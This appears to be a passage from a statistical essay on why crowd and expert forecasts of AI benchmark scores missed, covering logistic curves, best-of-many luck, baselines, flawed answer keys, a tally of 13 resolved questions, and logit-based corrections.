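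That comparison probably exaggerates what the new method contributed. Once developers had reasoning models, they put more of their effort into them, so older methods might have gained more than 6 points a year with the same effort. Ho and colleagues also dated the acceleration to April 2024, some months before o1.

Surprise at reasoning models explains the sudden miss of late 2024 well, but not the later ones. If it were the main cause, forecasts should have stopped being too low once everyone knew about these models. The AI Digest respondents who answered before o3 were about 30 points too low on FrontierMath, and those who answered afterwards were about 10 points too high, which fits this explanation. But LEAP's experts were again about 10 points too low the following summer, although some of them cited reasoning models as a reason to expect rapid gains. According to the Forecasting Research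 Institute, experts and superforecasters surveyed in the spring of 2026 had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. Even so, their forecasts of the time horizon in that survey already look too low.

### The steep middle of the curve

If scores follow a logistic curve from 0% to 100%, the same progress in logits adds more points near the middle of the curve than near either end. Scores rise at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the current score. They rise 13 times as fast at 50% as at 2%, and 1.6 times as fast at 50% as at 19%.

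A given gain in logits adds more points as a score rises towards 50%, and a forecaster who overlooks this can be badly wrong when the score is near zero. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 40.7% during the period of the AI Digest survey's forecasts, a gain of 3.5 logits. A forecaster who foresaw this progress but converted it into points at the rate that applies at 2% would have predicted about 9%. The early respondents' median forecast was about 11%, which suggests that they may have made this mistake, but a forecaster who understood how logits convert into points and did not expect o3 could have given the same answer.

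LEAP's participants knew about S-curves but disagreed about where the scores were on one. A participant with a high forecast expected gains to accelerate as scores approached 50%. A common view among those with low forecasts was that "the fastest…progress is behind us". A logistic curve that starts near zero is steepest halfway to its ceiling, so a score of 19% would be past the steepest point only if the ceiling were below 38%, and the best score passed 38% within months.

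In their longer forecasts, though, the experts seem to have expected progress itself to slow. The gain they expected falls even in logits, from 0.9 a year in 2025 to 0.3 a year after 2027. The curve does not explain this, because drawing a straight line through its steep middle would not produce such a slowdown.

### What developers try to improve, and what they publish

Once a benchmark is prominent, developers may work on it directly. Respondents with high forecasts for SWE-bench Verified pointed out that Anthropic often listed it first when announcing a model, and that some people's job was to raise the score. Those with the highest forecasts for RE-Bench reasoned similarly. LEAP's participants disagreed about whether developers would care about FrontierMath. Some thought mathematics was too useful in research for developers to neglect, while another wrote that progress after 2028 depended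 entirely on whether companies found the benchmark economically useful.

Forgetting this could explain low forecasts, but respondents to the AI Digest survey remembered it on SWE-bench Verified and still overestimated the score. They underestimated the score on Cybench, a hacking test. Many thought developers would avoid reporting a high score there because it would suggest dangerous abilities and bring scrutiny, but Anthropic published its 82%. Since only published results count toward the best score, a respondent who expected developers to withhold high scores could reasonably forecast a lower score than they thought AI could reach.

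It is hard to tell how much this belief mattered, because only a few dozen of the 345 people who forecast Cybench explained their answers, and Epoch AI calls its own reading a guess. Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were, which a company would have at least as much reason to stay quiet about. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise and 65% for autonomy, but only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and all three rose. Epoch AI concludes that distrust of OpenAI's reporting can't be the main reason for the 30%, because it would have lowered the other two forecasts as well. Respondents probably gave 30% mainly because they underestimated how much models could help non-experts. The Cybench respondents may likewise have underestimated the systems more than they distrusted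 the companies.

### The best of many results

A benchmark question resolves at the highest score any system reaches, and some of that score is luck. Suppose n equally capable systems take the same kind of test. Each has a true score μ, the share of such problems it would solve in the long run, and each result includes an independent random error with standard deviation σ. If the errors follow a normal curve, the expected best result is

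E(best) = μ + σ × e(n)

where e(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one system, 0.56 for two, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. On a test of N problems, σ is roughly √(μ(1 − μ)/N), so small tests give luck more room.

| Test | True score of every system | Expected best of 2 | Expected best of 5 | Expected best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 290 problems, like FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 40% | 42% | 43% | 44% |
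| 48 problems, like FrontierMath Tier 4 | 12.5% | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| 15 problems, like LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 14% | 19% | 24% | 28% |

The normal curve is a rough approximation for 15 problems, but an exact calculation changes the last row by no more than about a point.

LEAP's median expert forecast a best score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) for 2026. If the experts were thinking of a good system's typical score, they should have forecast about 24% for the best of five such systems. A single system with a true score of 14% would have a 5% chance of matching GPT-5.2's result, but the chance that at least one system would match it rises to 22% with five such systems and 39% with ten. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the question counts the best score on any set of problems, so each new set also gives systems another chance at a favourable selection of problems.

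When systems face the same problems, they share some of their luck, which makes the effect smaller. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, σ in the formula becomes σ√(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces the bonus by about 30%. The effect would still be visible on Tier 4. Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy by hand in October 2025, and GPT-5 Pro set the record of 13% by solving six problems, one more than Gemini. If three equally good systems each solved five problems on average, the best score among them would average between six and seven.

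This effect does not make forecasts too low if forecasters start from an earlier best score, because that score was also the luckiest of several. Any remaining effect depends on how many more results count by the deadline. Going from five results to ten adds only about 1, 2 and 3 points in the three cases in the table, far too little to explain a 20-point miss such as the one on Cybench.

Rules can also limit the effect. Manifold excluded scores that count the best of several attempts at a problem, though it still used the highest score from any system. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes forecasters who objected that AI systems get many attempts at beating a human score fixed in 2024. Good Judgment certifies superforecasters, so it has an interest in that objection, but more attempts do raise the chance that one of them beats a fixed score.

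### After a sudden jump

o3's jump from 2% to 24% on FrontierMath may have come from a change of method that could happen only once. Forecasters who treated it as the new normal pace would expect several more jumps like it. Epoch AI's reviewer thinks he made this mistake when he forecast a score clearly above 50%, and he says slight over-updating was common among respondents.

The baseline may better explain the typical respondent's miss. The median forecast after o3 was about 50%, which is 1.15 logits above the 24% that OpenAI had reported. Epoch AI's own score for o3 was 18.7%, and the same gain from there gives 42%, almost exactly the outcome. These respondents may therefore have judged the pace of progress about right but started from the wrong number. If the gain is measured in percentage points instead, the lower baseline accounts for about five of the ten points by which the median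 was too high. The baseline's actual share of the miss could lie anywhere between these two estimates.

Other forecasts were too high even after such a correction. The Metaculus median from February 2025 falls from 65.7% to 58%, still 17 points above the outcome. The reviewer made his forecast in May, after Epoch AI had published its own scores, so OpenAI's figure can't explain his error. Over-reaction to o3 seems a fair explanation for these errors.

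The same habit can make forecasts too low. The best score stayed at 29% from August to late October 2025, and Manifold's traders then expected almost no further progress. They assumed the pause would continue, as they had earlier assumed a jump would. Both forecasts would probably have been better if the traders had given less weight to the latest few months.

### The last stretch and the ladder of tiers

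Respondents who expected SWE-bench Verified to reach about 90% argued that scores rise quickly once they are on the steep part of the S-curve. They were right about the shape of the curve, but the best score was already 72%, which is past the steepest part. On a logistic curve with a 90% ceiling, scores rise fastest at 45%, and by 72% they rise at 64% of that rate. The last problems may also be unusually hard, which would slow progress more than a logistic curve predicts.

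Epoch AI's reviewer finds the overestimate puzzling and suggests it might be chance. Random variation in the test score is unlikely to explain it, because the forecast missed by seven points and the standard error of a score of 81% on 500 problems is under two. He also doubts that faulty problems kept the score near 80%, since other analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10%. However, early reviews of FrontierMath produced a similarly low estimate, and Epoch AI later had to address errors in 42% of the problems. It therefore seems more plausible than he allows that unnoticed errors limited the score.

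Forecasts for FrontierMath could also go wrong by assuming that a system masters the tiers in order, first the undergraduate problems and then the graduate ones, before it starts on research problems. The reviewer's argument for 75% made this assumption. But a hypothetical system that solved 70% of Tier 1, 45% of Tier 2 and 20% of Tier 3 would score 40% on the completed set without mastering any tier.

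Difficulty tiers can also lead to low forecasts, if forecasters believe that AI will not be able to solve the hardest tier. LEAP's participants saw a breakdown that put 75% of the problems in Tiers 1 and 2, and the experts' median forecast for 2030 was also 75%. The match may be a coincidence, since people like round numbers, but it is also what we would expect if many of the experts thought AI would still be unable to solve research problems.

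### Leaks, guesses and wrong answer keys

Some of the surprise might come from the tests rather than the systems. Leaked problems are unlikely to have had a large effect on FrontierMath scores, given the scores on held-out problems and Anthropic's scores. They are a concern because OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* acknowledges. Leaks are even less likely to explain the scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, which keeps adding problems from programming contests so that models are less likely to have seen them in training (Zheng et al., *LiveCodeBench Pro*, 2025). GPT-5.2 still scored more than twice what the experts had forecast for 2026.

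Guessable answers make FrontierMath a weaker measure of mathematical ability, but they are a poor excuse for a missed forecast. Forecasters were predicting the score, however a model obtained it, and models could already guess answers when forecasters saw the baseline. Guessing matters mainly for forecasters who based their predictions on whether AI could do real mathematics, since they might have been partly right about that and still wrong about the score.

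Corrected errors matter much more, but only for some forecasts. They can explain most or all of the apparent miss on Tier 4 in 2026. At the end of 2025, wrong answer keys were holding scores down, so the best score on a clean version of the test would probably have been higher than 40.7%. LEAP's forecast of 31% would then have been further off, while the late AI Digest respondents, at about 50%, might have been closer.

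### Which causes the evidence can separate

Forecast dates and benchmark versions are the most useful evidence for telling the causes apart. Dates help separate surprise at reasoning models from whatever kept forecasts low afterwards, and versions help separate progress in AI from repairs to the benchmark. Comparing forecasts on different subjects helps to rule out general caution about technology, since the crowd that Prieto studied underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing hardware and numbers of papers.

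Anchoring, extrapolating a slow trend and neglecting the S-curve are much harder to distinguish, because all three make the expected gain too small. A forecast of 31% from a baseline of 19% could come from any of them, or from a considered belief that progress would slow. Forecasters' written reasons are of limited help, because few people give them in open surveys, nobody reports having anchored, and a stated reason may be a justification for a number chosen on instinct. An experiment could isolate at least one cause by randomly splitting a panel in half and comparing the halves' median forecasts. Both halves could see the same score, with a prominent date shown to only one, or each half could see a different genuine score for the same system.

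## How often forecasts were too low

If median forecasts usually fell below the result by a similar amount, raising the next one by that amount should help, even if the forecaster doesn't know why past forecasts missed. Across three forecasting exercises, the results for 11 of 13 benchmark questions were above the median forecast, but this is much weaker evidence for such a correction than it looks.

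### The rules and the tally

A question counts if a group recorded a forecast of a benchmark result in advance and the outcome is final, even if the deadline has not passed. The Mathematical Olympiad counts as a benchmark, although its problems change every year. The group requirement excludes individuals such as Cotra, as well as *AI 2027*, a small team's scenario that predicted faster progress than occurred, according to the team's own *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

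Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives probabilities instead of medians for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In the table, the experts' probability comes first, and each probability is read as the chance of a result at least as high as the actual one. The medians for the second year of Steinhardt's contest come from his *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022).

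| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome | Direction | Time ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steinhardt's contest, first year** | | | | |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | too low | 10 months |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | too low | 10 months |
| Something-Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | slightly low | 10 months |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | too high | 10 months |
| **Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament** | | | | |
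| MATH | 21.4% and 9.3% chance | happened | too low | about 2 years |
| MMLU | 25% and 7.2% chance | happened | too low | about 2 years |
| QuALITY | 43.5% and 20.1% chance | happened | too low | about 2 years |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% and 2.3% chance | happened | too low | almost 3 years |
| **AI Digest survey for 2025** | | | | |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | slightly low | about 1 year |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | too high | about 1 year |
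| Cybench | 62% | 82% | too low | about 1 year |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | too low | about 1 year |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 40% | 40.7% | slightly low | about 1 year |
| **Steinhardt's contest, second year** | | | | |
| MATH | Metaculus 74%, Hypermind 64.1% | 69.6% | depends on the group | 11 months |
| MMLU | Metaculus about 82%, Hypermind 72.5% | 86.4% | too low | 11 months |

In the first 13 rows, eight forecasts were clearly too low, three were slightly low and two were too high. Some of these labels overstate the error. The experts gave the QuALITY result a 43.5% chance, so only the superforecasters clearly underestimated it. The RE-Bench error is smaller than the uncertainty in the score.

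The AI Digest survey's FrontierMath forecast was off by two problems out of 290. Other groups' forecasts of the same score were off by far more, some too high and some too low. The table uses the survey's forecast only because the survey's other four benchmarks are there too.

The tally is incomplete. Metaculus alone has resolved other benchmark questions, including three in September 2026. The tally also omits the 2019 tournament that Prieto analysed, because he reports its results by subject, without a median for each question. He found that benchmark forecasts were too low there as well, which supports the pattern. But he also cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, not all about benchmarks, that found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected too much progress.

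### Could 11 out of 13 be chance?

Suppose each outcome had an even chance of exceeding its median, and the questions were independent. There are 78 ways to choose 11 questions out of 13, 13 ways to choose 12, and one way to choose all 13. The probability of 11 or more underestimates is therefore

(78 + 13 + 1) / 2¹³ = 92 / 8192 ≈ 1.1%

A reader who would have been equally struck by 11 overestimates should double this to 2.2%. Either figure would normally count as good evidence of bias. It is fairly sensitive to what goes into the count, though:

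| Change to the count | Underestimates | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 of 13 | 1.1% |
| Leave out the Olympiad | 10 of 12 | 1.9% |
| Leave out RE-Bench and FrontierMath | 9 of 11 | 3.3% |
| Leave out every MATH and MMLU question | 7 of 9 | 9.0% |
| Add the second year, using Hypermind for MATH | 13 of 15 | 0.4% |
| Add the second year, using Metaculus for MATH | 12 of 15 | 1.8% |
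| The same, using Metaculus for FrontierMath too | 11 of 15 | 5.9% |

Underestimates are in the majority in every row. But choosing a different crowd for just two questions raises the probability from 0.4% to 5.9%.

### Thirteen questions, about three pieces of evidence

The test's weakest assumption is that the 15 rows are independent. MATH and MMLU account for six of them, and a single new language model can raise scores on several benchmarks at once. Some of the forecasters were also the same people. One commenter on *AI Forecasting Two Years In* had taken part in both Hypermind's contest and the tournament, though he skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result months before it was public.

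There is a standard adjustment for this kind of overlap. If n results each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average of n independent results has variance σ²/n. The correlated results therefore carry as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Thirteen questions with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 13 / (1 + 12 × 0.3), or about 2.8, independent questions. Three independent questions would all end above their medians by chance one time in eight. A normal approximation gives nearly the same probability. The share of underestimates has a standard error of about 30 percentage points, so the observed 85% is only 1.2 standard errors above one half, and a result at least that high would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

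The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. A correlation of 0.1 would leave 5.9 effective questions and a probability of about 5%, while a correlation of 0.5 would leave 1.9 effective questions and a probability of about 17%. Using the same correlation for every pair is also a simplification, since two MATH questions surely have more in common than a MATH question and an adversarial CIFAR-10 question.

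Adding more questions of the same kind would hardly help. At a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of independent benchmarks cannot exceed 1/0.3, or 3.3, however many a survey includes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's weaknesses. To measure bias, forecasters mainly need results from more separate periods of AI development, which they can get only by waiting.

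The adjustment uses the direction of each miss and ignores its size. A single very large miss, such as the one on MATH in 2022, is evidence that a particular forecast was badly wrong, but it is poor evidence about how often future forecasts will be too low.

### Questions that can close early in only one direction

A question about when an achievement will happen closes as soon as it happens and stays open until then, so an early tally can make even well-calibrated forecasts look too low. Suppose forecasters make 100 perfectly calibrated predictions of this kind, each with a median of eight years and the same chance of success in every year. After three years, about 23 of the events will have happened, all before their median dates. A tally at that point would show 23 underestimates of progress and no overestimates.

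The Olympiad question is of this type. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and the Olympiad question was among them only because an AI had won gold. A strict tally should leave it out, which gives 10 of 12. The questions on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY had fixed resolution dates, so they would have been counted whatever the result.

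More questions from the tournament could enter in the same way. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The question can resolve before 2030 only if the answer is yes.

Grading score questions early creates a similar problem, because only forecasts that were too low can be proved wrong before the deadline. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, a mid-year review of the AI Digest survey, reported that o3 had beaten the early respondents' FrontierMath median by the end of 2024, a year before the deadline. Nobody could say that the 88% forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high until 2025 was over.

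For this reason, the tally also leaves out the 2026 forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, which is certain to be too low but whose deadline has not passed. It leaves out three FrontierMath forecasts as well, Manifold's Tier 4 forecast for 2026 and the LEAP experts' forecasts for 2027 and 2030. All four medians are below the best score so far, if scores on the corrected problems count. Adding them would raise the tally to 15 of 17 and lower the probability of getting so many low forecasts by chance to 0.1%. But they would be added only because scores have already passed them, so none could have counted as too high, and the three FrontierMath forecasts may still turn out too high.

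### Misses that people write about

Surprising errors attract more attention than accurate forecasts. When Cotra gave up her 24-hour forecast for the time horizon, she wrote a separate post about it, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), but she had reported her overestimates for 2025 in a routine year-end review. An apparent underestimate also prompted her August review on Planned Obsolescence. News of AI proving theorems had convinced her that one of her predictions about mathematics had failed, so she checked all ten.

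Articles also repeat one another's evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute supports its conclusion about LiveCodeBench Pro with its earlier findings on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. A reader who counts articles instead of questions would count those three results twice.

A modest preference for publishing underestimates could have a large effect. If forecasts were too low half the time but people were twice as likely to publish the low ones, two thirds of published forecasts would be too low. There would then be about a 14% chance that at least 11 of 13 published forecasts were too low, even if the questions were independent.

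The 13 questions have some protection against selection bias because they came in sets that the organisers had fixed in advance. Both overestimates are in the tally because they belonged to those sets. However, people may remember a whole contest because of its misses, and Steinhardt's first year is famous mostly for the miss on MATH.

### By time ahead, benchmark and group

The 15 questions divide as follows, with the AI Digest survey's median standing for FrontierMath:

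| Questions | Number | Too low | Too high | Depends on the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 1 year ahead | 11 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| About 2 years ahead or more | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mathematics and written exams | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Software, hacking and computer use | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Video and images | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four longer forecasts were too low, but they come from one tournament and all concern mathematics or written exams, so the table can't separate the effect of time from that of the subject.

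For MATH, the date of a forecast seems to matter more than how far ahead it looks. Hypermind's August 2021 forecasts for June of 2023, 2024 and 2025 were too low by 49, at least 39 and at least 43 points, respectively. In July 2022, just after Minerva's result, the median Metaculus forecast for June 2025 was 88%. This was about 7 points too low if the 94.8% score from Barnett's question also counts under the Metaculus question's rules. A three-year forecast made after Minerva was therefore much closer than a ten-month forecast made before it.

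Hypermind's forecasts were too low on five of six questions, and Metaculus's on one of three. Metaculus underestimated the MMLU score in 2023 but overestimated MATH in 2023 and FrontierMath in 2025. The difference between Hypermind and Metaculus could be due to chance. If both crowds had the same tendency to forecast too low and the questions were independent, a gap at least this large, with Hypermind too low more often, would occur about 23% of the time. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters were both too low on all four AI questions, so the direction of their errors doesn't distinguish the two groups.

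### Correcting a forecast

To correct a median m for a tendency to be too low, a forecaster can add a fixed amount d in logits:

logit(m′) = logit(m) + d

This keeps the corrected median below 100%. For the eight of the first 13 questions with medians and outcomes in percentages, the median error was +0.28 logits and the mean error was +0.43. The 2022 MATH result pulled up the mean, so a shift of 0.3 logits is reasonable to try.

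The forecaster widens the interval by multiplying the distance from the median to each end, again in logits, by a factor w. The AI Digest survey gives no reason to do this for forecasts one year ahead, since about 81% of its 80% benchmark intervals contained the outcome. The same respondents needed wider intervals for AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI found that only 57.7% of those 111 intervals contained the result.

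Longer-range benchmark forecasts may need widening too. Steinhardt's median for MATH in 2024 was 80.7%, almost the same as that of the tournament's experts, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. In logits, the distance from his median to his 95th percentile was about 1.4 times theirs. By August 2023, with another year of information, Metaculus gave a 15% chance that the score would exceed the experts' 95th percentile and a 7% chance that it would exceed his. Steinhardt thinks practice explains why his interval was wider, since most novices make such intervals too narrow.

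The invented forecast from the start has a median of 40% and an 80% interval from 25% to 60%. With d = 0.3, the median moves from −0.41 to −0.11 in logits, or 47%. With w = 1.5, the upper end moves from 0.81 logits above the median to 1.22 above it, which puts it at +1.11, or 75%. The lower end moves from 0.69 below the median to 1.04 below it, which puts it at −1.15, or 24%. The last two columns give the interval score, where lower is better, for the same two outcomes as before.

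| Version | Median | 80% interval | Score if the outcome is 41% | Score if the outcome is 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 25–60% | 35 | 185 |
| Shifted | 47% | 31–67% | 36 | 117 |
| Widened | 40% | 19–69% | 50 | 108 |
| Shifted and widened | 47% | 24–75% | 51 | 51 |

Making both changes worsens the interval score by 16 points if the original forecast was good and its interval already wide enough, but improves the score by 134 points if the outcome is far above the original forecast. The changes are therefore worthwhile for a forecaster who thinks a large surprise is fairly likely.

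The shift can also be tested on real forecasts. The four questions in the first year of Steinhardt's contest had a median error of +0.28 logits too, so a forecaster could have chosen 0.3 from those results alone and applied it to the AI Digest survey:

| Benchmark | Survey median | After the shift | Outcome | Error before, in points | Error after, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 90.8% | 80.9% | −7.1 | −9.9 |
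| Cybench | 62% | 68.8% | 82% | +20.0 | +13.2 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 66.9% | 72.6% | +12.6 | +5.7 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 47.4% | 40.7% | +0.7 | −6.7 |

This shift, based on the most famous underestimates in the record, would have barely helped three years later. It would have improved two forecasts and worsened two. The average absolute error would have fallen from 10.1 to 8.9 points, but only from 0.54 to 0.53 in logits.

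Adjusting forecasts upward would have worsened those made just after a jump in scores. Metaculus' median of 65.7% for FrontierMath in February 2025 would have become 72%, more than 31 points above the result. The adjustment would also have hurt forecasters who already expected fast progress. The AI Futures Project reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleague Thomas Larsen did worst, relative to other respondents, on RE-Bench, where both had forecast too much progress. Both were good forecasters overall, finishing in the top tenth of the survey.

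Forecasters can also overshoot by correcting twice. When Steinhardt forecast the MATH score for June 2023, he listed his past underestimates as a reason to aim higher. He arrived at 71%, then raised his forecast to 73% because the Metaculus median was 74%. The score was 69.6%, so the last adjustment more than doubled his error. He left his MMLU median at 82% after seeing that it was close to the crowd's, and the score was 86.4%.
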